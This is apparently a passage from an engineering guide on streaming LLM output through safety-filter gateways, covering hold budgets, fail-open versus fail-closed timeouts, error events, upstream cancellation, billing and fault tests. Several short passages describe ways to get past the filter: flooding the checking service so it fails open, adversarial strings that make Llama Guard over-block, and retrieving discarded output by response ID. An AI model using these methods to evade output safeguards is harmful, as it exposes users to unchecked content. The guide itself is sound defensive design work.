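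Rules could also have different outcomes when they run out of time. A press release from Traefik Labs (2026) describes "critical" guards, whose failure blocks the request, and "optional" guards, whose failure the gateway only logs, but the company's blog post for the same launch says every guard blocks equally. The product's reference documentation also says that any error ends the request. LangWatch lets operators choose separately whether requests and complete responses fail open or closed, but each setting applies to all the rules in that direction.

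To support optional rules, a gateway would ignore a late optional rule's cleared position and release the text once the required rules had passed it. The optional rule's time limit must be shorter than the hold budget, or a rule that should never stop an answer could end the stream. In the three-rule example, suppose the sentence filter is optional and never returns a verdict. The classifier passes the chunk after 480 milliseconds, so the gateway has at most 20 milliseconds left to stop waiting for the filter and release the text.

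## Ending a timed-out stream without releasing held text

If the hold budget runs out before a required rule returns a verdict, the gateway must either release the held text (fail open) or end the stream without it (fail closed). In the boiler example, failing open would send the tenant the engineer's phone number, while failing closed would show the tenant four sentences and an error.

### The case for failing open

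LangWatch's gateway releases streamed text if a check takes longer than 50 milliseconds. LangWatch argues that a stalled stream is worse than some unchecked text. In earlier documentation, it called this timeout behavior an "explicit contract decision" that no setting could change.

The short limit suits a gateway that checks every small piece of the stream separately. A 400-token answer can arrive in about 400 pieces. If the gateway checked them one after another and each check took the full 50 milliseconds, the answer would take 20 seconds instead of eight. With a two-second limit, it could take more than 13 minutes. A gateway that collects larger chunks makes far fewer checks, so it can wait longer for each one.

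LangWatch's argument is weaker against a gateway with a hold budget, because held text can't stall the stream for longer than the budget. When the budget runs out, the gateway either releases unchecked text or cuts the answer off, and some users would still prefer the unchecked text.

The argument also depends on checks rarely timing out. Even the fast classifier in *Persona Guardrail* would exceed LangWatch's 50-millisecond limit on more than a tenth of its checks. If an overload pushed every check past that limit, the rule would stop working. The gateway records each skipped check, but LangWatch says the whole answer is not checked after streaming, so the skipped text is never checked.

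For complete answers, LangWatch's gateway does the opposite, waiting up to five seconds for a verdict and by default refusing the answer if none arrives. Turning on streaming therefore also changes what happens when the checking service is down.

The technical disclosure *Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting* (Assuncao, July 2026) describes a filter for public chat boxes that require no login, such as one on a marketing website. The filter holds the whole answer, checks it with a pattern filter and a neural classifier, and replays it in the original pieces if it passes, so users see none of a blocked answer. But all the safety components are "strictly soft-fail", which presumably means that the filter fails open, releasing the answer if a check breaks.

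Assuncao's promise of "zero-leak" output would then cover only answers that the filter actually checks. If the classifier alone fails, the pattern filter may still catch exact matches. A separate kill switch, which does fail closed, controls whether the chat box is available. It can limit the damage from a broken classifier only after someone notices the fault and uses the switch.

### The case for failing closed

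Checks tend to time out when traffic is heavy. Akka argues that a check that fails open would stop enforcing under the load that makes enforcement matter. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the checking service and then asking for something the filter would normally block. If the gateway fails closed, the attacker gets only an error, but all other users get errors too.

tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a post on an engineering blog, describes such an outage as a recurring pattern, without naming a company. The language model works normally all night, but the safety classifier times out and every request fails for 40 minutes. The post points out that a service that fails closed needs two systems to be up at once. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the service is available about 99.8% of the time. In a 30-day month, that doubles the expected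 downtime from 43 minutes to 86.

The same post warns that attackers can make a filter block harmless requests. It cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, wrongly flag more than 97% of the requests that contained them. Any filter that blocks faces this risk, but it isn't an argument for failing open on a timeout, because the classifier returns its verdict in time and the timeout setting is never used.

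Suppose a chatbot gives 15 answers a minute, 1% of them are unsafe, and its filter normally catches all of those. During a 40-minute outage of the filter, failing open releases six unsafe answers, while failing closed withholds 594 harmless ones. Failing closed is therefore the better choice if one unsafe answer does more harm than 99 lost answers. If only 0.1% are unsafe, the threshold rises to 999. An attacker who knows that the filter is down can push the unsafe share far above usual, which favors failing closed.

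Whether to fail open or closed depends on what the chatbot does. Lin suggests strict failure where regulated data is involved and says availability may come first for a low-risk internal assistant. According to the tianpan.co post, ten minutes of failing open is acceptable for a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches accidental secrets, but not for a chat product whose users include children. The housing association could reasonably fail open on general advice and fail closed on answers that draw on staff documents.

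The post also suggests falling back on a check that takes less compute, such as a pattern filter or a smaller classifier, when the main one fails. The fallback must finish before the hold budget runs out, so with a two-second budget and a fallback that takes up to 100 milliseconds, the gateway must stop waiting for the main check after 1.9 seconds. The operator must also be willing to release text based on the fallback's result alone. A pattern filter can replace a classifier that detects phone numbers, but not one that detects threats.

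Many teams never make the choice deliberately, because the outcome depends on how their code handles an exception. For example, Mend's *Error handling* documents a library of safety checks in which a check that crashes returns, by default, a result with "execution_failed" set to true and "enforcement_triggered" set to false. An application that reads only "enforcement_triggered" treats the crash as a pass.

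### AISIX's failure settings

As of version 0.11.0, the AISIX gateway by default blocks requests and answers that it cannot check. Earlier versions let a request through if a rule's checking service was unreachable and the rule's configuration left out the "fail_open" setting. This change can surprise operators who upgrade without changing their configuration, because outages that used to go unnoticed now produce errors.

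The upgrade can also weaken a filter. In earlier versions, "fail_open" had no effect on AISIX's built-in keyword and personal-data rules. Now it does, so a rule that already had it set to "true" will let through some content that the gateway cannot read. API7 tells operators to review these rules before upgrading.

For rules that call an outside service, "fail_open" covers only requests and "output_fail_open" covers answers, so an operator who wants the same behavior in both directions has to set both. The built-in rules have only "fail_open", which covers both directions.

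Neither setting affects a held stream that AISIX cannot read or one that outgrows its buffer. The separate setting for a full buffer works only on the Chat Completions and passthrough routes. The routes for OpenAI's Responses format and Anthropic's Messages format always refuse the answer when the buffer fills.

API7 reasons that "fail_open" covers checks that did not run, and that releasing text the gateway already holds is a separate decision. That distinction is hard to maintain, since a timed-out check also leaves held text unchecked. API7 does not list timeouts among the exceptions, so when "output_fail_open" is true, AISIX apparently releases the held text if a checking service times out. An operator who wants a fail-closed hold budget should leave the setting at false.

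### The shutdown order

When the hold budget runs out, a fail-closed gateway should first mark the stream as ended, so that it ignores any later verdict. It should then discard the held output, send the client an error and close the connection, in that order. It can start canceling the upstream request as soon as it has marked the stream, without waiting for the client.

The gateway has to discard the held text before it closes the connection. Many libraries send whatever remains in a buffer when a program closes a stream normally, so a "close" call could deliver the held text.

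Some services store a stream so that a client can reconnect and continue where it left off. If the service stores text as it arrives from upstream, a client that reconnects after a timeout could receive the unchecked part from storage. The store should therefore contain only text that the gateway has released, and so should any cache that reuses answers for later users. An audit record can include unreleased text because the client cannot read it. When a rule blocks text, for example, Akka's software writes the text and the reason to an interaction record. An operator who keeps such records needs to restrict who can read them.

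The error message can leak text too. LangWatch warns that an evaluator's reason for a refusal can quote the input that failed, and the gateway passes this reason to the caller. If a rule that checks answers did the same, the client could receive the phone number in the explanation for withholding it. A timeout produces no such reason, so the gateway should send a fixed error message.

If the deadline passes when the connection has accepted only part of a server-sent event, the gateway should send the rest of that event before the error. Otherwise, the client reads the two as one garbled message. Sending the rest is safe because its text has already passed the filter. If the client has stopped reading and the connection accepts nothing more, the gateway cannot deliver an error and should close the connection after a short wait.

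### Before and after the response starts

An HTTP response begins with a status code, such as 200 for success or 503 for a temporarily unavailable service, and the gateway can't change the code after sending it. If the gateway waits to send the code until it releases the first text, it can still respond to a timeout on the opening chunk with a 503 and an ordinary error message, which most client software already handles.

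Waiting causes a problem when the upstream model is slow to start. WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, the standard for the format, suggests sending a comment line about every 15 seconds as a keepalive. A comment is part of the response body, so the gateway has to send the status first. If the model takes 30 seconds to produce its first word, the gateway may therefore have to commit to a 200 before the hold budget starts to run.

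After a 200, the error has to travel inside the stream. For a timeout, it could look like this:

```
event: error
data: {"error": {"type": "filter_unavailable", "code": "hold_budget_exceeded", "message": "The safety check did not finish in time. This answer is incomplete."}}

```

The names in this example are illustrative, because the WHATWG standard defines how to send an event but not what an error should contain. The blank line at the end is essential, because the standard requires a client to discard the error event if the stream ends before that line arrives.

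The gateway must not send anything that marks a normal finish, such as the finish reason "stop" or the closing message "[DONE]" in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, or "message_stop" in Anthropic's format. The finish reason "content_filter" is also wrong for a timeout, because it indicates that a rule flagged the text, but no rule had returned a result.

### Recognizing an incomplete response

HTTP/1.1 has its own way to show that a response is incomplete. A server that does not know a response's length in advance can send it in pieces, each labeled with its size, and mark the end with a piece of size zero. HTTP also calls these pieces chunks, but they are unrelated to the chunks of text that a filter checks. Under *RFC 9112*, the HTTP/1.1 standard, a client should not treat such a response as complete unless the zero-length piece has arrived.

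A gateway that cannot send an error event can therefore close the connection without sending the zero-length piece, but not every client treats the missing piece as an error. Stenberg (2021), a developer who left Mozilla in 2018, recalled that the company had tried to do so in Firefox. Widely used web software often left the piece out, and after the resulting bug reports Mozilla decided against strict enforcement. Browsers may have changed since then, but an operator should not rely on a missing piece alone when the gateway can send an explicit error.

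After successfully sending an error event, the gateway can end the HTTP response normally by sending the zero-length piece. This piece shows only that the client has received the whole HTTP message, which in this case ends with an error.

The gateway should also close the connection in stages. RFC 9112 warns that if a server closes abruptly and then receives more data from the client, the server's TCP reset may erase data that the client has received but not yet read, which could include the error event. To prevent this, the gateway stops sending but keeps reading until the client closes its side or confirms that it received everything, and only then closes fully.

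EventSource, the browser's built-in reader for server-sent events, reconnects automatically when a stream ends, even if the response ended normally. After a timeout, it would request the answer again, and the page might add the new text to the old. To prevent this, either the page has to call "close()" when it receives the error event, or the gateway has to answer the repeated request with status 204, which stops the browser from reconnecting.

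In EventSource, an "error" event can also come from the browser, which creates one when a connection fails. A page's "error" handler receives both the browser's events and the gateway's, and can tell them apart because only the gateway's carry data. EventSource cannot send a request body, so applications that send the user's question in the body read the stream with other code and do not reconnect unless a developer programs them to.

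### How AISIX and LangWatch report errors

AISIX returns errors in the format the client already uses, so the same timeout looks different on different routes. The table, based on API7's *Headers and Error Codes*, shows how a client can tell a failed check from text that broke a rule.

| Route | What the client receives | What identifies a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions, complete answer | Status 422, type "content_filter" | Code "guardrail_unavailable" |
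| Chat Completions, streamed | Status 200, then an error event of type "content_filter" | Wording of the message |
| Anthropic Messages, streamed | Status 200, then an error event of type "invalid_request_error" | Wording of the message |
| Responses, if the provider supports the format | Status 422, type "content_filter" | Code "guardrail_unavailable" |
| Responses, if AISIX translates the format | Status 200, then an error event with code "content_filter" | Wording of the message |
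| Realtime | A WebSocket error with code "content_filtered", then a close | Wording of the message |

On the streamed routes where AISIX has already sent a 200, the type and code are the same for a timeout and a content-policy block, so the client has to search the message to tell them apart. After a timeout, the message contains a tag such as "lakera_timeout", which means that the Lakera checking service took too long. After a policy block, the message cites a content policy and contains no tag. Searching the message is workable because the tags come from a fixed list.

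The error type on the Anthropic route, "invalid_request_error", is also misleading. It suggests a bad request, so client software may not retry, even though the request was fine and the checking service was slow. AISIX uses this type because Anthropic's format has a limited set of error types and no field for a code. A gateway that adds a hold budget could not fix this without departing from the format its clients expect.

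LangWatch sends an error event when a provider fails partway through an answer, but not when one of its rules blocks a chunk. According to LangWatch, the rule "stops the stream rather than raising an error on it", and the caller keeps the text already sent. The stream then ends with the usual "[DONE]". Earlier LangWatch documentation described an error event with the code "stream_chunk_blocked" for a blocked chunk.

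When LangWatch blocks an answer partway through, the result looks like a short answer. If a rule stopped the boiler answer at the fifth sentence, the tenant would see four sentences and no sign that anything was missing. A careful client might detect that the message with the finish reason never came, since LangWatch forwards nothing from the model after the blocked chunk. LangWatch's checks on streamed text always fail open, so a timeout never ends a stream this way. But a fail-closed gateway with the same design would hide every timeout from its users.

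### Why a timeout needs its own code

A timeout and a policy match call for different responses, because a request that timed out may succeed a few seconds later, while one that a rule blocked will probably be blocked again. The wording on the screen should differ too. If a tenant asks about a boiler and the filter is slow, the tenant should not be told that the answer broke a safety policy.

Many gateways temporarily stop using a model provider after repeated failures. In its earlier documentation, LangWatch counted provider errors as failures but did not count policy blocks, since a provider whose text breaks a rule is still working. A hold timeout should count against the provider if the upstream stalled halfway through a chunk, but not if the check was slow. The gateway can distinguish these cases by whether it had already submitted the text for a check, and it can record the cause while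 still sending the client the same code for both.

For complete answers, LangWatch returns status 403 for a policy block and 503 when it cannot reach the checking service or gets no answer in time. However, if an evaluator crashes, it returns a 403 with the code "guardrail_blocked", the same as for a real block. AISIX's metrics distinguish crashes more clearly. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* explains that the gateway counts both real blocks and failed checks as "blocked" but labels the failed checks with an error type.

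Clients should rely on codes rather than messages where they can. LangWatch describes the code as the stable identifier and warns that the wording of messages changes.

### The text already on the screen

The client should treat an answer as complete only when it receives a normal finish marker with a reason. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Response That Returns 200 Then Fails* explains that a closed connection is not enough, since it may mean the model finished, a proxy timed out or a server crashed. The post also notes that some model servers put error details inside an ordinary streamed message. A client that does not inspect each message may print the raw error as if the model had written it. If the user sees nothing after a failure, LangWatch advises developers to log the raw stream and check whether their client is ignoring the error event.

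After a timeout, the tenant still has the first four sentences, which passed their checks. The client has no safety reason to remove them, but it should mark the answer as incomplete. Someone who sees only four steps of a six-step safety procedure could mistake them for the whole procedure. RFC 9112 gives a similar example of a browser that shows drug interaction information and needs to tell the user when part of it is missing.

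A policy block may be different, because the blocked text can change the meaning of what came before. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) recommends designing the screen so that the client can retract text it has already shown, but the blog's post on safety classifiers calls removing text that someone has already read "theater". Removal still keeps the text out of later screenshots and copies. For a timeout, a short notice below the text is usually enough.

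Software that processes answers should follow a stricter rule than human readers and discard any incomplete answer, because half a data file or half a computer program is usually worthless. The client should also avoid saving an incomplete answer as finished, or the model will receive it in the next turn as a complete answer. A system that grades samples of live answers may also score the incomplete text as poor writing, and the team may then look for a fault in the model when the cause was a slow filter.

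### Interrupted tool calls

A fail-closed gateway releases only complete tool calls, so a timeout should leave the client with either all of a call or none of it. The client can still receive a partial call if the connection is lost, or at any time if the gateway forwards fragments without checking them.

The client should never run an incomplete tool call. A call's arguments are written in JSON, and most incomplete JSON can't be parsed, which is a useful safeguard. But some clients repair the text by adding the missing quotation marks and brackets. If the model is writing a request to delete the folder "reports/old" and the stream stops after "reports", a client that repairs the fragment would delete the whole "reports" folder.

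In Anthropic's format, a "content_block_stop" event shows that a tool call is complete, so a gateway that ends a stream early must not create one for an unfinished call. In the Chat Completions format, the client should wait for the finish reason before running any tool call.

Sometimes the text before a tool call passes the filter, but the call does not arrive in time. The tenant might read "I'll book an engineer for Tuesday" even though the client never received the booking request. Since the client has run no tool, it can display a message that no booking took place.

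### Retrying

The client can usually retry after a timeout, but it should wait first. If every client repeats a failed request twice without a pause, the checking service can receive up to three times its normal load when it is already having trouble. Clients should wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that they do not all retry at once. One automatic retry followed by a "Try again" button is a reasonable limit for a chat window.

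The gateway can suggest how long the client should wait before retrying. Before the response starts, it can use the standard "Retry-After" header. Once the response has started, it can put a number of seconds in the error event, as AISIX does in the errors it sends when a customer exceeds a spending limit. The server-sent events format also has a "retry" field, but it only sets how long EventSource waits before reconnecting.

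Streams that end with neither an error nor a finish marker are harder to classify. The tianpan.co post on failed streams recommends retrying them a limited number of times and logging each one, because a high rate usually indicates a proxy is cutting off long connections.

A new attempt will probably produce a different answer, so the client should replace the first four sentences rather than add to them. Otherwise, the tenant may read two contradictory sets of instructions. Some systems can instead ask the model to continue from the last text the user received, which saves money on long answers. With a fail-closed filter, the model has to write the discarded part again, and the gateway has to check the new version like any other text.

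Tool calls make retries riskier. If the client booked an engineer before the stream timed out, the retry may repeat the booking request, and the tenant could end up with two appointments. The client should record the calls it has run and either include their results in the new request or ask the tenant before running a similar call. The same call often has a different identifier in a new attempt, so the client has to compare the tool's name and arguments.

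## Cancelling the upstream request

The error message ends the tenant's stream but doesn't stop the model from generating. A gateway keeps two connections for each answer, one to the client and one to the upstream, and closing the client connection doesn't close the upstream one. If the gateway keeps reading from the upstream and discards the text, the model generates the whole answer. If the gateway stops reading but leaves the connection open, the upstream may still generate the whole answer and keep it in memory.

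Suppose a chatbot is writing a 1,600-token guide to repair rights at 50 tokens per second when a two-second hold budget expires on the first chunk. The model has 1,500 tokens left after writing 100, so without cancellation it generates text nobody will read for another 30 seconds. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a standard price of $20 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon from December 2026. At that price, each uncanceled stream wastes three cents.

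For an operator who runs the model, the lost capacity matters more. If 15 such answers start every minute and each takes 32 seconds, about eight are in progress at any time. If the checking service fails and the gateway cancels every stream after two seconds, the average falls to half a stream. If the gateway instead only closes the clients' connections, the server still carries eight streams, or 16 if every client retries once. An outage in the filter can therefore overload a model server that was working normally.

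Some upstreams also run tools during a request. Gemini, for example, can search Google, and Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 searches above a monthly free allowance. An unwanted search costs little, but an upstream that can book engineers might make a booking half a minute after the tenant saw an error. Cancelling the request can prevent tool calls that haven't started, but can't undo any already made. The client therefore can't assure the tenant that no booking was made, which it could do if it ran the tools itself.

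### Closing the connection

When the hold timer expires, the gateway must first notify the code that made the upstream request. Many libraries accept a cancellation signal for this purpose. The example in AI SDK's *Stopping Streams*, from an older version of the toolkit, forwards the signal from the browser's request to the model call. That signal fires when the browser disconnects, but the browser is still connected when a hold times out. The gateway therefore needs its own signal, which either the timer or a disconnection can trigger.

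How the gateway cancels the request depends on the protocol. An HTTP/1.1 connection carries one response at a time and has no message for canceling it, so the gateway has to close the connection. Some libraries instead read an unfinished response to the end so they can reuse the connection, which here would mean waiting for the remaining 1,500 tokens. Developers need to choose the option that closes the connection immediately.

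HTTP/2 carries many answers over one connection, so closing it would cut off other tenants. The gateway resets a single stream by sending RST_STREAM with the code CANCEL, and it must ignore any text that still arrives on that stream. Many servers limit how many resets they accept because attackers in 2023 overwhelmed websites by rapidly opening and resetting streams. A filter outage that times out hundreds of streams at once could look like such an attack, and the server might close the whole connection.

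A proxy between the gateway and the provider has to repeat the cancellation signal on its own connection to the provider. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Abort Your Provider Billed Anyway* says that most proxies detect a disconnection only when they next try to send something. At 50 tokens per second, that is about 20 milliseconds later. But if the budget ran out because the model stalled halfway through a chunk, the proxy has nothing to send, and the request may stay open until the stall ends.

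Services that call each other over gRPC can pass a cancellation down the chain if each call inherits the context of the one before it. CloudWeGo's *Stream Lifecycle Control Best Practices* describes this for Kitex, an open-source framework. One of Kitex's streaming protocols also includes the name of the service that started the cancellation in the error message, so an operator can trace a cancelled request back to the gateway.

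### Inside the inference server

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, starts two tasks for a request. One produces the response and the other waits for a message that the client has disconnected. Whichever finishes first cancels the other. Once a streamed response begins, the response object takes over listening for the disconnection. The developers avoided the simpler method of asking the web framework whether the client is still connected, because it doesn't work with middleware, the extra code that operators often insert for tasks such as logging.

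The abort then has to reach the scheduler, which decides what the GPU works on next. Servers like vLLM generate text for many requests together, and each step usually adds one token to each answer. In a 2024 version of vLLM, an abort took effect at the next pass through the engine's loop, so the model could generate about one more token before stopping. According to vLLM's documentation, the scheduler's function for ending requests does nothing if a request has already left the queue, so a late or repeated abort is harmless.

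According to an automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How is vLLM handling internal queue requests?*, clients cancel a request by closing the HTTP connection, and no official endpoint can abort one by its ID. A gateway in front of vLLM's web server therefore depends on every proxy between them to pass on the disconnection.

Programs that connect directly to an engine may need to send an explicit message to cancel a request. *smg-grpc-client 1.6.0* on docs.rs documents a library that connects to vLLM and several other engines over gRPC. According to its developers, the engine gets no signal to stop when a caller abandons a stream early, so the library sends an abort request whenever a program discards an unfinished stream.

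Larger installations add more hops. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* covers Dynamo, which splits model serving between a front end and a group of workers. When a client disconnects, the front end cancels the request and every linked request on the workers. If the front end crashes, the workers detect the broken connection instead.

Dynamo has two commands for cancelling a request. One stops generation but leaves existing output in the stream, and the other also signals the engine not to deliver that output. The second suits a hold timeout, because the gateway will discard whatever arrives, but some engines may not support it. With either command, the engine has to detect the signal and stop. NVIDIA warns that its worker metric counts cancellation signals received, not requests that ended.

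### Background jobs

OpenAI offers a background mode for answers that can take several minutes. A background job continues if the connection drops, and the client can later resume the stream from a numbered event. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary response, but a background job needs a separate cancel call with the response's ID, so the gateway should save that ID as soon as it arrives. The gateway can safely repeat the call, because a second one only returns the final response. The call works only for background jobs, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*.

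Users have reported failures of both methods. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says that closing the connection ends generation. Another replies that a stored response, requested without background mode, appeared ten minutes after the connection closed. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) describes canceling a background job on Azure within a second of starting it. The status changed to "cancelled", then a few minutes later to "completed", and the full answer was available. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation is "best effort" and advised discarding such results. These are isolated reports, and the services may have changed since, but a gateway should handle either failure.

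For a fail-closed filter, the leftover answer is a possible leak as well as a cost. OpenAI keeps background output for roughly ten minutes even if the developer turns storage off, so text that the gateway has discarded can still exist upstream. A client with the response ID and a valid key could fetch it without going through the filter. To prevent this, the gateway should withhold the provider's key from clients, give them its own ID in place of the provider's response ID, and refuse to resume a response that has timed out.

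### One signal for the whole request

A timeout should also stop any checks that are still running. The checking service may already be overloaded, and if a rule calls a hosted language model, an abandoned check is another uncanceled request. The simplest design gives all this work one cancellation signal:

```
work = one signal shared by the upstream request,
       its retries and every blocking check

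stop(cause):
    if ended: return
    ended = true
    work.cancel(cause)        # returns immediately
    start cleanup(cause)      # runs separately
    discard held output
    send the error and close the client's stream

cleanup(cause):               # does not use the "work" signal
    if upstream is a background job:
        send the cancel call; wait at most 5 seconds
        if it fails, try once more
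    record the cause and the estimated tokens
```

Cancelling the `work` signal closes the HTTP/1.1 connection or resets the HTTP/2 stream. Clean-up needs to run independently of that signal, or the gateway would cancel its own cancel call. A monitor-only check can also have a separate signal if the operator wants to record its result.

The gateway can't delay the error until the upstream confirms that it has stopped. Closing an HTTP/1.1 connection or resetting an HTTP/2 stream produces no such confirmation. A call to cancel a background job does get a reply, but a stalled service may take a long time to send it. If the gateway waited five seconds for that reply, a tenant with a two-second budget would wait seven seconds for the error. The "ended" flag already keeps late text from the tenant, so the gateway doesn't need the confirmation.

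### Fallback that restarts the request

Many gateways try a second provider when the first one fails. LangWatch's gateway can do this until it writes the first piece of the stream to the client, and the failed attempt stays hidden from the client. After that it doesn't switch, because joining two providers' streams would mix up tool call identifiers and count tokens twice.

A gateway that holds output can still fall back to another provider during the first hold, because it has not yet written any output. If the hold budget runs out then, the fallback code may treat the cancelled request as a provider failure and restart the answer with another provider. The budget is timed from the arrival of the new text, so each attempt can stay within it while the tenant's total wait keeps growing. With three providers and a three-second budget, the holds alone could last nine seconds.

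The fallback code should therefore check the "ended" flag before every attempt. A client library that automatically retries broken connections can cause the same problem, so the gateway should cancel through the library instead of closing the connection directly.

Switching providers can't help when the check was slow, because the new answer needs the same check. It could help if the upstream stalled and the tenant has received nothing. An operator who wants to allow fallback in that case should discard the first answer, cancel its request and limit the total wait across all attempts. The gateway should decide whether to fall back before it calls "stop", because that function ends the client's stream.

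### Resumable streams

Some applications let a user reload the page and continue reading the same answer. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, which documents a toolkit for web applications, describes a run that continues after the client disconnects and writes its output to a log, which the client reads when it returns. *LLM streaming*, a published set of coding rules, notes that a page refresh and a closed tab look identical to the server. Canceling on every disconnection would therefore stop users from resuming an answer after a refresh.

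The same rules recommend cancelling immediately if a stream can't be resumed. For resumable streams, they leave the choice to the product's designers, who might cancel if nobody reconnects within a set number of minutes, or only when the user presses a stop button. A one-minute grace period would save nothing on the 1,600-token answer, because that answer takes only 32 seconds to write. It is more useful for agents that work for much longer.

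A hold timeout, unlike a disconnection, means the gateway will not release the rest of the answer, so it should cancel the upstream request even if the stream is resumable. The log should contain only released text, so the hold budget applies to text waiting to be logged and keeps running while no client is connected. If the budget expires, the gateway should also record the error in the log so that a returning client doesn't wait for more text.

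### Who pays for a canceled stream

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, lists which of them stop work when a client aborts a stream. It says that OpenAI, Azure and Anthropic stop processing and billing immediately, while AWS Bedrock, Google, Groq and Mistral keep generating and charge for the complete response. The list still includes OctoAI, which closed its service in 2024, so other entries may be out of date too.

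The providers' own documents are less clear. OpenAI tells developers to cancel an ordinary response by closing the connection, but does not say in those instructions what they will be charged. Users on its forum expect to pay for a few tokens beyond the last one they received. *Api Billing for streaming if I close connection midway* gives an estimate of two or three, and *What's the timing OPENAI charged?* gives one of usually seven to 15. At $20 per million tokens, 15 tokens would cost $0.0003.

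tianpan.co gives a much higher figure of 180 extra tokens per canceled request, which it attributes to an unnamed team. It suggests that the signal took three or four scheduling steps of about 50 milliseconds to arrive. At one token per step, 180 tokens would take nine seconds, so the explanation doesn't fit the figure.

Anthropic bills for output up to the point where its own filter stops a stream, but that is a different event from a customer closing the connection. Microsoft says that charges depend on whether billable processing took place, and that the HTTP status alone doesn't determine them. In an earlier version of the same page, Microsoft said that customers paid for any request the service had processed, even if it ended in a timeout error.

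Google Cloud charges only for requests that return status 200, but this offers little protection for a stream, which normally sends its 200 before any text. According to a reply in the Google forum thread *Do I get charged for generated tokens if client disconnects*, the customer pays for every token the model had already generated. If OpenRouter's list is right and generation continues after a disconnection, the customer could eventually pay for the whole answer.

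Since November 13, 2026, Google has also charged for Gemini 4 answers longer than 32,000 tokens when the request fails because of a client or server timeout. The charge covers the tokens that the customer can retrieve. This rule does not settle how Google bills a shorter answer that a gateway cuts off.

If the 1,600-token answer times out after 100 tokens, the output costs $0.002 when cancellation works and $0.032 when it doesn't. Limiting answer length bounds the cost when cancellation fails. Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one answer, which would cost $20, but a 2,000-token limit caps the output charge at $0.04. tianpan.co recommends setting the limit at a small multiple of the 95th-percentile answer length. The limit should leave room for hidden reasoning, which Google bills as output, or it may cut off ordinary answers.

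### Missing token counts

Providers usually report a request's token count at the end of the stream, so a gateway that cancels early may never receive it. LangWatch warns that a stream without a count is recorded as using zero tokens, which lets it bypass spending limits unnoticed, and recommends an alert whenever this happens. On a gateway with a hold budget, a burst of timeouts could trigger many alerts. A user who found a way to cause timeouts could also keep generating text without using up their allowance.

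The usual remedy is to estimate the token count. *Streaming LLM APIs Can Quietly Give Free Tokens*, by the developer Solanki, describes code that runs whenever a stream ends. If no count has arrived, the code counts the tokens in the prompt and output with OpenAI's tokenizer. The result is only approximate for models that use a different tokenizer, and it misses hidden reasoning. Anthropic includes the number of input tokens in the first event of the stream, so the gateway only has to estimate the output.

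A fail-closed gateway should keep two output counts. The first covers everything the gateway received from upstream, including text it discarded, and approximates the provider's charge. The second covers only the text the gateway released, which is a fairer basis for deducting from a user's allowance. In the example, the first count is 100 tokens and the second is zero.

The operator should label both counts as estimates and compare the first with the provider's bill. Microsoft tells customers to treat invoices and meter records as authoritative, but those records can arrive late, so comparing totals over several days is more reliable than comparing them minutes after an outage.

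## Testing and monitoring the limit

When every check passes quickly, a gateway with a hold budget behaves like one without one, so a reviewer has to cause failures on purpose. The test needs a fake upstream that sends text on a fixed schedule, a fake checking service that can delay or withhold verdicts, and a client that records when each byte arrives. Running them all on one machine lets them share a clock.

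### Five faults

In these tests, the budget is two seconds, a chunk is 50 tokens, and a normal check takes 0.1 seconds. The fake upstream sends a numbered token every 20 milliseconds. All times are measured from the first token's arrival at the gateway.

The gateway releases tokens 1 to 50 at 1.08 seconds. Token 51 arrived at 1.00 seconds, so the next deadline is at 3.00 seconds. The first four faults affect the text after token 50. Each time limit allows 0.1 seconds for a late timer. The error codes are illustrative.

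| Fault | Client receives | Error code | Upstream | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second check never answers | Tokens 1–50, then an error | hold_budget_exceeded | Stops after about 150 tokens | 3.1 s |
| The second check passes at 3.05 s | Tokens 1–50, then an error | hold_budget_exceeded | Stops after about 150 tokens | 3.1 s |
| Upstream goes silent after token 70 | Tokens 1–50, then an error | hold_budget_exceeded | Connection closed | 3.1 s |
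| 300,000 bytes arrive at 1.50 s and checks stop answering | Tokens 1–50, then an error | buffer_limit_exceeded | Connection closed | 1.6 s |
| An operator loads two rules with incompatible budgets | No change to current service | Configuration error naming both rules | No request under the new settings | Before the settings take effect |

The tester should repeat the first fault on the opening chunk. If the gateway waits for the first release before sending a status code, the client should get a 503 within 2.1 seconds and no answer text.

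The tester should pair the late-verdict test with one in which the check passes at 2.90 seconds and the gateway releases tokens 51 to 100. The tester can then run about a thousand streams with verdicts arriving up to 20 milliseconds before or after the deadline. Some streams will continue and some will end, but none may deliver answer text after an error.

The expected result of the stall depends on the gateway's design. If the gateway submits partial chunks early, it should check and release tokens 51 to 70, and the hold budget should not end the stream. To test the budget on such a gateway, the fake upstream sends half of token 71's event at 1.40 seconds and then stops sending. The filter cannot clear the fragment, so the gateway should return the error at 3.40 seconds. A gateway that starts its clock only when an event is complete will fail this test.

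The burst test uses a buffer cap of 262,144 bytes, AISIX's default. The gateway should stop when it reaches the cap, well before the deadline. A gateway that avoids the cap by pausing its reads should fail the test, because the hold clock does not count unread text.

The fifth fault checks the feasibility test for combined rules. The tester can load the 500-millisecond secrets rule together with the classifier that needs 4,080 milliseconds, then send an ordinary request to confirm that the old settings still apply. Apache APISIX has a simple test of this kind for its own stream limit, which sets the limit to zero and checks for status 400 and a response that names the invalid setting.

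The plan also needs a control with no fault. A clean 500-token answer takes about ten seconds to write and must arrive complete, with a normal finish. Without this control, a gateway that ended every stream after three seconds would pass the first three tests. A gateway that relied on a one-second timeout for each check would also pass the first test, because the second check starts at 1.98 seconds and would time out at 2.98. The stall test would catch this gateway, because no check is running during the stall and so the timeout can't fire.

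### The marker string

Comparing the client's text with tokens 1 to 50 catches most leaks, but withheld text can also reach the client through an error message, a cache or a resumed stream. The tester therefore places a marker, such as "HELD7F3A91", in the text that the gateway should discard, then searches for it in everything the client can obtain. That includes response headers, the error event and whatever the client receives when it reconnects or repeats the request.

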